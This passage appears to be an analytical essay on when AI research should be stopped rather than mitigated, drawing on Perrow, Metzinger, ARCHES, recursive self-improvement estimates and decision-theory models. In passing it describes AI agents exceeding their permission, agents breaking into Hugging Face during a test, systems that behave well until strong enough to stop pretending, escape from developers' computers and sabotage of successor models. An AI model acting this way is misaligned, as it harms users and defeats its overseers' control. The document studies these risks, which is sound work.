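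Many real safety measures can both prevent a failure and limit its damage. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, for example, can stop an attack before it starts or cut it short afterwards. Whether such a measure does more good than harm depends on how well it works, which people have to find out case by case. Weak versions may be worse than nothing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a similar result using a mathematical model of bargaining between companies that create general-purpose AI and companies that adapt it. In that model, weak safety rules can backfire, while adequate standards for both groups improve safety and performance.

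### When the climber can come down

In the story, the bystander can hand over the chalk or keep it, but nobody suggests that the climber should come down. A commenter on *AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong objected that Cappelen and colleagues had overlooked the main safety measure people were calling for, a pause or halt. This is a fair criticism of the core argument, though they do mention a ban on some AI research as a possible policy consequence.

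If developers stop for good at power 1, before anything has failed, the damage from later failures is zero, compared with 4 if they continue without safety measures and 25 if they continue with them. Counting harm alone, stopping is better than withholding safety measures, but it also gives up whatever good the more powerful systems would have done. If developers pause and then resume with the same methods, the system may still fail at the same power, just later.

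A lasting stop also removes the case against safety measures. If the climber stays at four feet, chalk just makes her less likely to fall. Similarly, the bookkeeping company could stop building new agents and keep fixing the copies its customers still run, and the fixes wouldn't lead to anything more powerful.

A stop to AI research would be hard to sustain. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of building nothing more advanced than the AI of 2010. This would prevent catastrophes if everyone did it, but more capable systems are so valuable that many developers would build them anyway.

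The argument that safety measures make the eventual failure worse also fails if developers would go ahead anyway. The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, published in Scientific American, that imperfect safety work enables irresponsible development, and he calls for a global pause. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed with Hunt that no safety method will be perfect, but thought that raising the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2% might still be better than nothing.

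The earlier calculation makes a q of 0.02 far too low because it assumes that developers without safety measures would get only as far as power 2. If they will reach power 5 regardless, raising q from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces the expected damage from 24.75 to 24.5, and every further increase helps. The disagreement is about whether safety work determines how far developers go. Another LessWrong reader accepted that the argument counted against their own alignment methods, but also noted that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising methods at all.

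### Accidents as warning shots

Preventing a small disaster might make a larger one more likely if the small one could have led to a ban on research into dangerous AI systems. *AI Survival Stories* illustrates this with a safety measure that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts the research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the measure and destroys humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose "accident leveraging", which means using accidents and near misses to win such a ban.

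Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) object to this argument in *Automation and its Discontents*, published in the same journal, *Philosophy of AI*. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be needed. They also doubt that this would work. Companies can describe a small accident as a glitch they can fix, and a huge one may come too late for a ban to help. There may be no warning at all if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Campaigners who did nothing to prevent an accident will also have trouble using it to argue for safety.

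Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want to put more resources into using accidents to bring about policy changes. This answers much of the ethical objection, but it also makes the proposal less radical, since people can prevent every accident they can and campaign after the ones that happen anyway. The remaining question is how to divide money and effort, and the three philosophers accept that their answer might make accidents more likely.

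The Hugging Face breach fits the worry about glitches quite well. OpenAI tightened its procedures and has since released one of the models involved. California sued, but no ban followed. But a breach without casualties is a poor test of how people would respond to a disaster.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about jobs lost to rapid automation to build support for a ban, even if this means supporting faster automation for a time. They grant that their plan is ethically dubious, though less so than exploiting accidents. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that labour unrest has usually delayed automation rather than ended it, with occasional exceptions such as New Jersey, where drivers may not pump their own petrol. They add that unrest in one country does little to constrain other countries, and that AI becomes harder to remove as more people use it.

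### Safety work that makes AI easier to sell

A more modest criticism, which doesn't assume that failure is certain, is that safety work speeds up AI development because safer systems sell better. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Alignment researchers developed it partly to make models follow human intentions, and Sterri and Skjelbred note that it was arguably crucial to commercial success.

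Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that RLHF made little difference to revenue because simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. One critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have. The critic credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. The $10 billion figure is a guess, and there is no way to test it.

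The best reply, from the same discussion, is that someone else would have done the work. The team behind ChatGPT already specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after the success of GPT-3, so it would probably have found RLHF or something equally good. This is a strong reason to think that RLHF or a substitute was coming, but a weaker reason to think it would have come just as soon, and the criticism is about speed. If others would have done the same work, safety researchers also can't take much credit for its benefits.

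The criticism applies only to some safety measures. RLHF made models more useful, but many measures make them slower, more expensive or less capable, so developers are tempted to skip them. Mara's rule that customers must approve every email could reduce sales or increase them. Some firms would find it tiresome and buy a rival product, while others would never have given an agent access to their accounts without it.

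## Criteria for stopping rather than mitigating

Someone who shares these doubts about safety work still has to decide which lines of research should stop. The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a way to decide in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of nuclear plants, chemical works, ships and other systems that can kill hundreds of people at once. He sorted technologies into those society should abandon, those it should restrict, and those it should tolerate and improve.

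### Perrow's sorting

Perrow thought that some systems are bound to have accidents because of how their parts fit together. If a system is interactively complex, small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If it is also tightly coupled, trouble in one part spreads to others before the operators understand it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, four separate faults combined within thirteen seconds. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

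Perrow sorted technologies by two measures, which Ohio University's *Book Review* sets out. Catastrophic potential is the harm that accidents could do, whether they start with one broken part or several interacting faults. The cost of alternatives is what people would have to pay or give up to get the same benefit another way. Perrow wanted society to abandon technologies with high catastrophic potential and a low cost of alternatives, including nuclear weapons and nuclear power. He wanted to restrict some marine transport and DNA research, because they are a little less dangerous or harder to replace, and to tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic. He admitted that the balancing was impressionistic.

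The placement of nuclear power is the most doubtful part. When Germany closed its reactors, its power stations burned more fossil fuel. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the social cost at €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. It concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

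The accident record also counts against Perrow. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* attributes 433 deaths to Chernobyl and 2,314 to Fukushima, while fossil fuels kill millions of people every year. Hydropower has a worse record than nuclear power, almost entirely because the Banqiao dam in China failed in 1975 and killed about 171,000 people. Perrow classed dams as systems with simple interactions, so a catastrophe doesn't require complex ones.

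Engineers criticize Perrow for a different reason. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) accepts that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, but objects that he considered only one remedy, adding backup parts. Backups do make a system more complex. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace dangerous materials, simplify the design, or loosen the coupling so that operators have time to think.

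In Perrow's defence, a death toll counts only the deaths so far. At the time of Three Mile Island, the industry had 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 came from large reactors. People who run dangerous systems can also be badly wrong about them. Before the Challenger disaster, Space Shuttle managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000 per mission, while engineers and technicians put it at around 1 in 100 or 200. After Fukushima, Perrow (2011) still asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists whether some industrial systems should exist.

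The German figures are harder to answer because they concern what people actually do after abandoning a technology. If they replace nuclear power with coal, many people die as a result, and Perrow's own method would place nuclear power in a milder group. The objection corrects his classification of nuclear power but doesn't refute his method.

However, the method is too coarse for AI research. CAIDA's *normal accidents*, a page from an internet research centre, quotes the book's closing advice to abandon a technology because "it is beyond your capabilities". Whether that advice applies depends on which capabilities people lack. They may be unable to see a failure, or they may see it but be too slow to stop it. Splitting Perrow's two measures into parts and adding a question about harm during the research itself gives eight criteria. Pairs of cases that differ in only one respect show how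 much each criterion matters.

### How bad one failure can be

**Irreversibility** means that no later action can undo the harm. Suppose two copies of the bookkeeping agent each delete a firm's accounts. One firm has a backup from the previous night and loses a day's work, while the other has no backup and loses its records permanently. People still drive even though fatal crashes are irreversible, and likewise the second firm's loss is no reason to end research on bookkeeping agents. The firm should have made a backup before giving the agent access.

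**Scale** is the most harm a single failure can do, relative to the community that absorbs it. Ohio University compares two cases in which 50 people die. In one, they die in traffic accidents across a whole state over a holiday weekend. In the other, they die in a town of 100 downwind of a nuclear plant. The two are equally bad by standard calculations of lost life expectancy, but the state carries on much as before, while the town may never recover.

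When harm is both irreversible and large enough, nobody is left to repair it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, express this by dividing risk by people's ability to cope:

Risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope

The multiplication signs in the formula mean only that the factors interact. If people lose control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope may be zero, which makes the risk limitless because the formula divides by it. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that nobody can tolerate such a failure even once. They are right about that, but deciding which research to stop also requires considering how likely the failure is, since treating the risk as limitless would rule out any activity with the slightest chance of ending humanity.

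### Whether anyone can respond

**Speed compared with the response** is the time between the first sign of failure and serious harm, relative to the time people need to notice, decide and act. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is fast enough if an agent needs two hours to copy a hospital's patient records, but not if it needs ten minutes, because the agent would finish copying before anyone has to decide.

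AI can also speed up the harm more than the response. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that AI could help people design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture each dose of vaccine and give it to a patient. In cybersecurity, by contrast, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI.

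**Detectability** means that a failure changes something people can observe while there is still time to act. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open for 140 minutes and released a third of the coolant. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. With a light that showed the valve's real position, the operators could have seen the fault at once, and installing one doesn't require closing the plant. Poor detectability is a reason to stop only when nobody knows how to build an instrument that would reveal the failure.

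**Containability** means that people can confine the harm, once they have noticed it, to something they control. The DuPont family expected its early gunpowder mills to explode from time to time, so it built each mill with heavy masonry at the back and sides and a thin wooden wall facing the river. An explosion then threw debris into the water. If the wooden wall had faced the next mill, the same explosion could have destroyed both. An advantage of containment is that nobody has to predict the cause. Dulac and colleagues make the same point about lifeboats, which are useful whatever sinks the ship.

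Damage limitation needs all three, so a serious weakness in any one of them can defeat it, however strong the other two are.

### What causes the danger, and what people lose by stopping

**Whether the fault lies in the design or the aim** depends on whether another design could achieve the same aim without the danger. Imagine two factories that store equal amounts of the same poisonous gas. One uses it to make pesticide, as Union Carbide did at Bhopal in India, where a leak in December 1984 killed about 2,000 people immediately. The other sells it as a weapon. The pesticide maker may be able to switch to a harmless ingredient, and Dulac and colleagues count such substitutions among the most effective safety measures. The weapons maker can't switch, because its product has to be poisonous to work. Biologists who oppose creating mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules,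 similarly object to the aim itself.

This criterion affects whether it makes sense to pause the research or discontinue it. If the fault is in the design, researchers can pause until someone finds a better one, but if the fault is in the aim, waiting won't help and discontinuing the research is appropriate.

**Whether people can get the benefit another way** is Perrow's second measure. As the German case showed, the comparison should be with what people would actually do instead. Two countries might run identical reactors, but one could replace the power with spare hydropower while the other would have to burn coal. The country with hydropower has a much better reason to close its reactor, even though both reactors are equally dangerous.

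### When the experiment is the harm

The remaining criterion is **whether the research does harm before any deployment**. Suppose a laboratory trains a robot to avoid damage and never releases it. If the robot feels pain, rather than only processing damage signals as numbers, the decision not to release it does nothing to reduce that pain.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Such research could cause suffering on an enormous scale, since conscious machines might one day outnumber people. Nobody can calculate this risk, because science has no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that would apply to hardware as well as brains. Metzinger considers it unethical to run an incalculable risk of that size, especially when the result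 may be irrevocable.

Metzinger proposes a moratorium until 2050 with a built-in review, since new evidence could end the ban early or extend it. He also wants more research on what suffering is, and lists four conditions a system must meet to suffer, including conscious experience and a conscious model of itself. If designers could reliably block any one of these conditions, the system could not suffer. But Metzinger admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might itself produce the first cases of it.

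*Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) describes how researchers could discover that a system was conscious, and should have been protected, only after running a test that may have harmed it. The paper proposes introducing protections in steps while the research continues.

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) replies to Metzinger that well-chosen research can reduce the danger, for example by giving developers a way to assess systems for consciousness during or after training. It describes his proposal as a moratorium on AI consciousness research, which is broader than what he asked for. Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate research that tries to measure consciousness from research that tries to produce it. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) separates them, recommending that nobody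 intentionally build conscious AI, whose benefits it considers speculative, and that researchers work on tests for consciousness instead.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. The ban would protect nobody if machines are not the kind of thing that can suffer.

Metzinger's argument is strongest against deliberate attempts to create consciousness, because the harm would happen in the laboratory, nobody could reliably detect it, and people would lose little by not trying. The argument is weaker against companies that might create consciousness by accident. A ban on "knowingly" risking it gives a company a reason not to investigate the risk, and Fernandez and colleagues warn that developers might suppress evidence of consciousness to evade regulation.

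### Prepotence

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, combine several of the criteria in a single concept, which they call prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would have effects that are both:

- **Transformative:** they change the Earth at least as much as humanity has done so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
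- **Unstoppable:** no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in it agreed to try. Steering the change in another direction doesn't count as stopping it.

A system could become prepotent by outperforming all the world's scientists and engineers together, by copying itself faster than people can intervene, or by persuading nations to hand over their resources. It would not need to be better than people at everything, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent host by getting past its immune system.

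Critch and Krueger think that people probably would not survive a prepotent system unless someone took great care to make it safe, because humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air and complex food, while machines already operate under the sea and on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would therefore be fatal to us. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would take this risk instead of building highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent. The burden is then on developers to name a benefit that only a prepotent system could provide.

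The definition is a little too strict as a test for stopping research. It excludes any technology that people could halt together but won't because they are competing with each other, and such a technology might do just as much damage.

Critch and Krueger examine 29 AI research directions one by one, rather than giving a single verdict on AI research. The directions include how AI systems can learn people's preferences and how to shut systems down safely. For each, they explain how it might help humanity survive, describe existing work, and discuss possible harmful side effects. They kept directions that might do harm, because removing them would have left "a very empty document". They also say their assessment method is far from mature.

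Such a review can miss a danger that arises only when projects are combined. In one of their examples, Group A runs an AI system that manages machine-learning projects but lacks one key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that provides this ability, and Group A's system finds it, uses it and becomes prepotent. A reviewer who looked at each project separately could reasonably have approved both.

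### Which criteria are enough together

None of the eight criteria is enough by itself to justify ending a line of research. Four conditions built from them are jointly sufficient for stopping, provided that the failure has a realistic chance of happening:

1. A single failure could do irreversible harm on a scale that leaves nobody able to repair it.
2. People could not respond in time, because the failure would be too fast, too hard to detect or impossible to contain.
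3. Nobody has a design that achieves the aim without the danger.
4. The failure could happen during the research, before anyone decides to deploy the result.

If the last condition isn't met, keeping the product off the market is enough, as long as nobody steals or copies it. Deciding how likely the failure must be to justify stopping requires a numerical comparison.

The one exception is research that offers the only way to prevent another disaster of the same size, such as an engineered pandemic. Stopping that research could be as dangerous as continuing it. Otherwise, having another way to get the benefit is a reason to stop, but not a requirement. It can still justify stopping when the four conditions are only partly met, as in Metzinger's case. People would survive an explosion of artificial suffering and could end it if they recognised it, but the case for a ban is still good because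 researchers can study suffering without trying to create it.

The table applies the criteria to the bookkeeping agent and to autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most of the research that produces more capable AI systems.

| Criterion | Agent that exceeds its permission | Autonomous recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Staff can correct most entries but can't unsend emails | People might lose control permanently |
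| Scale | One firm, or many if they share a faulty update | Possibly everyone |
| Speed compared with the response | The agent waits for approval | AI may improve faster than companies and governments can react |
| Detectability | Logs record each action | Nobody has an agreed way to measure progress |
| Containability | The company can switch the agent off | A capable system might escape its developer's computers |
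| Design or aim | Mara blames the design, Jonas the aim | Disputed |
| Harm before deployment | None if the team tests with fake accounts | Possible, since the work happens inside the companies |
| Benefit another way | Software that only recommends | Slower research that people direct |

### An agent that exceeds its permission

Mara's plan to fix the agent fits the criteria better than stopping does. Jonas may be right that the aim is at fault, since even the best combination that Zhang and colleagues tested overstepped in about a tenth of runs, but that doesn't justify stopping when the damage is small, visible and mostly repairable. The company may reasonably choose to sell software that only recommends, because that alternative is cheap, but the danger doesn't require this.

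More capable agents can change this answer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also exceeded their permission, during a test and faster than staff responded. Since the companies could repair most of the damage, the criteria support pausing such tests until containment improves. Chan and colleagues warn that future agents might keep running outside their operators' systems and form lasting networks that act against human interests. The harm might then be irreversible, and the case for ending the research would be much stronger. So a decision to mitigate a known failure type should apply only up to a stated level of ability.

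### Whether recursive self-improvement is an extreme case

"Recursive self-improvement" has two senses. In the broad sense that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, the gains from one round of research increase the capacity for the next, and people, AI agents and automated tests may all share the work. In the autonomous sense, AI systems propose, evaluate and carry out the improvements with little human direction. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), some version of the loop already operates.

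The evidence suggests that AI companies are quickly giving AI systems more autonomy. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's own figures. AI systems wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

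Whether this leads to an explosion depends partly on r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1.5, doubling the research effort multiplies this workforce by about 2.8 (2 to the power of 1.5), and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, the workforce grows by a factor of only about 1.6, and progress slows.

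Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. But experiments need computing power, and a large training run can take three months or more, so progress may well be slower than that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds that efficiency gains alone eventually stall, because the tasks that AI still can't do hold up everything else.

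Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for a halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They expect people to lose control of superintelligent AI by default, because the field barely understands its systems and has no robust way to steer them. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually to use it. The halt would last until researchers had justified confidence that they could resume without catastrophe, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

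Their argument covers frontier AI in general but is especially strong for recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that the process may speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond, and the response would need all three to keep up.

Barnett and Scher treat the fault as one of design, because they hope that a more mature field will eventually develop the technology safely. Roman Yampolskiy goes further and argues that people can never fully control an AI system more intelligent than they are. If he is right, waiting will never produce a safe design, and the right response is to discontinue the research.

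The opposing view is that careful engineering can make the risk small. Dulac and colleagues don't discuss AI, but their reply to Perrow shows how this might work. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and required aircraft to stay far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. AI developers could similarly pause after each new model and test it thoroughly before letting it work on the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a similar way of slowing development in his essays on pacing. AI might also speed up safety research.

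Dulac and colleagues point out that the organisations researchers praise for their reliability understand their technology almost completely. Frontier AI is more like the Space Shuttle, which was less well understood. The Shuttle had just over 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and at any time NASA was allowing flights despite more than 3,000 waivers for problems it had not fully resolved.

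Safety also has to hold every time, because each model helps build the next. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", where a 99% chance of success is two nines and 99.9% is three. If developers build twenty generations of models, each with an independent 99% chance of staying under control, the chance that all twenty do is about 82%. With three nines it is 98%, which still leaves a 2% chance of an irreversible disaster. The generations may not be independent, because a misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successors.

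Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that a permanent loss of control would do enormous damage. They disagree about how likely it is, which depends mainly on how fast a failure unfolds, how easily it can be detected, and whether the fault lies in the design or the aim.

On speed, the estimates of r support a halt, but they rest on limited data and assume full automation. Detectability is currently poor because there is no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research, and much of the evidence is inside the companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal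 use. They split over whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured more transparency. The sample may not represent the field, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through contacts or recommendations.

Whether the fault is in the design or the aim depends on what developers are trying to achieve. If they want better AI systems, they can change the design by adding a long stop for testing between models and still keep the benefit. If they want the fastest possible progress without human interference, the stops defeat the purpose, and the fault is in the aim. The two forms of recursive self-improvement therefore call for different responses. AI-assisted research in which people can examine and reject each new model calls for mitigation. The autonomous form meets all four conditions for stopping if r is above 1 and other bottlenecks don't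 slow it down, because nobody yet has a reliable way to detect a dangerous acceleration or a design known to keep it under control. That supports a halt until researchers have both, and permanent discontinuation only if Yampolskiy is right.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI systems, how fast their algorithms are improving and what incidents occur internally. They don't call for an immediate halt. Barnett and Scher's Off Switch would need much of the same information, because governments have to detect an acceleration before they can stop it.

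## Weighing mitigation against stopping under uncertainty

The four conditions for stopping apply only if the failure has a realistic chance of happening. How big a chance that is depends on what people stand to lose, how well mitigation works and what stopping costs. Stopping is better than continuing with mitigation when

s × p × (1 − m) × L > B

- p is the chance of catastrophe if the research continues without mitigation.
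- m is the share of that risk that mitigation removes.
- L is the loss from a catastrophe.
- s is the share of the remaining risk that stopping removes.
- B is the benefit people give up by stopping, in the same units as L.

Suppose p is 0.1, m is 0.8, L is 1,000 and B is 15. Mitigation cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 2%, which leaves an expected loss of 20. If stopping removes all of the remaining risk (s = 1), it prevents an expected loss of 20 and gives up 15, so stopping is better. If other developers carry on and stopping removes only half of the remaining risk (s = 0.5), it prevents an expected loss of 10 and still gives up 15, so mitigation is better. The two options are equal when s is 0.75.

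Better mitigation can also change the answer. With s at 1, stopping is no longer the better choice once m exceeds 0.85. But small errors in m matter a lot when mitigation works fairly well. If mitigation removes 70% of the risk rather than the assumed 80%, the expected loss is 30 instead of 20.

### Small risks that recur

p and B have to cover the same period. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Suppose that continuing for 50 years brings a total benefit of 15 and that L is 1,000. Comparing that benefit with one year's expected loss of 10 would wrongly favor continuing, because the expected loss over the whole period is about 395. If the benefit is instead 15 every year, continuing is the better choice, provided L includes the future benefits that a catastrophe would cut off.

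*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk from each frontier company, for example at 1% a month. If three companies each posed that much risk for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 42%.

### The value of waiting

The formula compares continuing with stopping for good. People can also pause, find out more, and then decide.

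Suppose a line of research is worth 100 if it is safe and does 300 units of damage if it isn't, and there is a 20% chance that it isn't. Going ahead is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

Now suppose that a pause would reveal whether the work is safe but reduce the gain by a tenth. Researchers would then go ahead only if the work was safe, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. Waiting remains the better choice unless the delay reduces the gain by more than three quarters.

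The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a simple version with two periods. Developing a tract of land in the first period commits the owner to development in the second, whereas preserving it leaves both options open. Analysts miss this advantage if they replace the uncertain future benefits with an average, as Fisher admits he did. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studies a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests, and proves that using averages leads to too many irreversible decisions, even if the decision-makers don't mind risk.

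Economists call the value of learning before an irreversible decision quasi-option value. In the example, a pause that produced no information would be worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12. A pause that revealed the truth would be worth 72, so the information is worth 60. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that this value is never negative but that going ahead immediately may still be right. If the delay reduced the gain by 80%, for instance, waiting would be worth only 16, less than the 20 from going ahead.

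A pause therefore needs a plan for learning something. Without one it is worth 12 here, which is worse than not pausing at all.

### When people can learn only by continuing

The main objection is that doing the work may be the only way to learn the truth. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for doing some of it. An oil company that wants to know whether there is enough oil off the California coast has to drill exploratory wells. But they think people can usually study environmental harm without development. For example, biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. They also ask how much development is necessary, since a few test wells may be enough.

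Researchers can reduce some of the uncertainty about AI without training anything more capable, by studying how existing models reason or building better monitors. But they may not be able to find out how a much more capable model behaves until they have one.

Suppose the only way to learn the truth in the example is a trial that risks a share f of the full damage. The trial is worth 72 − 60f. If it could do a tenth of the damage, it is worth 66 and researchers should run it. If it could do all of the damage, it is worth 12, because they would learn the truth too late to use it. Containable experiments have a low f. Autonomous recursive self-improvement might have an f close to 1, because the experiment itself is what could go wrong.

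A middle course between going ahead and waiting is to limit how fast a technology is scaled up. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and that cannot reverse the scaling. The firm may also suffer less from the harm than society does, or gain more from success. They prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator doesn't have to know how the firm learns. A firm that goes slower than the limit does so because it expects to learn something useful, and its caution also benefits society. They give no figure for AI, and their model has only one firm, so it leaves out races between companies.

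### Precautionary rules for catastrophes

All of these calculations need a value for p. Precautionary principles are meant for cases in which nobody has a reliable one. For example, the Rio Declaration of 1992 includes a weak version for environmental policy, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

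One way to make precaution exact is the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, it is far too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option, even if the 5 is very unlikely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

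1. People cannot know the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Frontier AI arguably meets all of these except the second. Someone who expects AI mainly to make goods cheaper may care little about the gains, but someone with a disease that AI might help cure has good reason to care a great deal.

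The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols also concentrates on the worst threats, and defends a Catastrophic Precautionary Principle for climate policy. In this view, different circumstances call for different precautionary principles. Hopster points out that Hartzell-Nichols, like Gardiner, requires a threat to be at least minimally plausible, so people need not prepare for every disaster somebody can imagine.

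The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too. Halting AI research might delay a defence against an engineered pandemic, so a rule against every serious risk would forbid both the research and the halt. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), describes a dilemma in which strong rules forbid the very precautions they call for, while weak ones such as the Rio Declaration's are trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Limiting the rule to plausible risks doesn't help if the precaution's side effects are also plausible.

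Steel thinks proportionality, which means matching the precaution to the risk, answers Sunstein, but adds that other defenders of precaution have left the idea too vague. A reasonable way to apply it to AI is to judge a halt by the same standard as the research. If a halt could plausibly cause a catastrophe of its own, people should look for a narrower measure, such as pausing only the largest training runs. If it would cause only ordinary losses, they can support it without contradicting themselves.

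Sunstein also thinks that precaution is obviously right when it prevents a catastrophe with almost no sacrifice, but that this is little help because real policies involve hard trade-offs. Steel considers Gardiner's rule open to this criticism. The criticism is also fair for AI, where the hard part is deciding how much the benefits matter.

### How much risk the benefits are worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asks how long people should use an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, they should continue as long as

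δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a typical person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more.

If δ is 1%, people should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is about one in three. If δ is 2%, people should stop when v reaches 5, which the United States has already passed, so they should shut the AI down immediately. Raising δ by one percentage point therefore reduces the period of use from 40 years to zero, and Jones says that both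 risk figures are made up.

The answer depends just as heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. The case above has γ = 1, where wellbeing has no upper limit. With γ = 2, wellbeing is capped, and people should stop after four and a half years even if the yearly risk is only 1%.

In a second version, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting under Jones's model.

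| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, but longer lives justify a lot. In the model, extra years don't lose value the way extra goods do, so people can trade them directly against the risk of dying.

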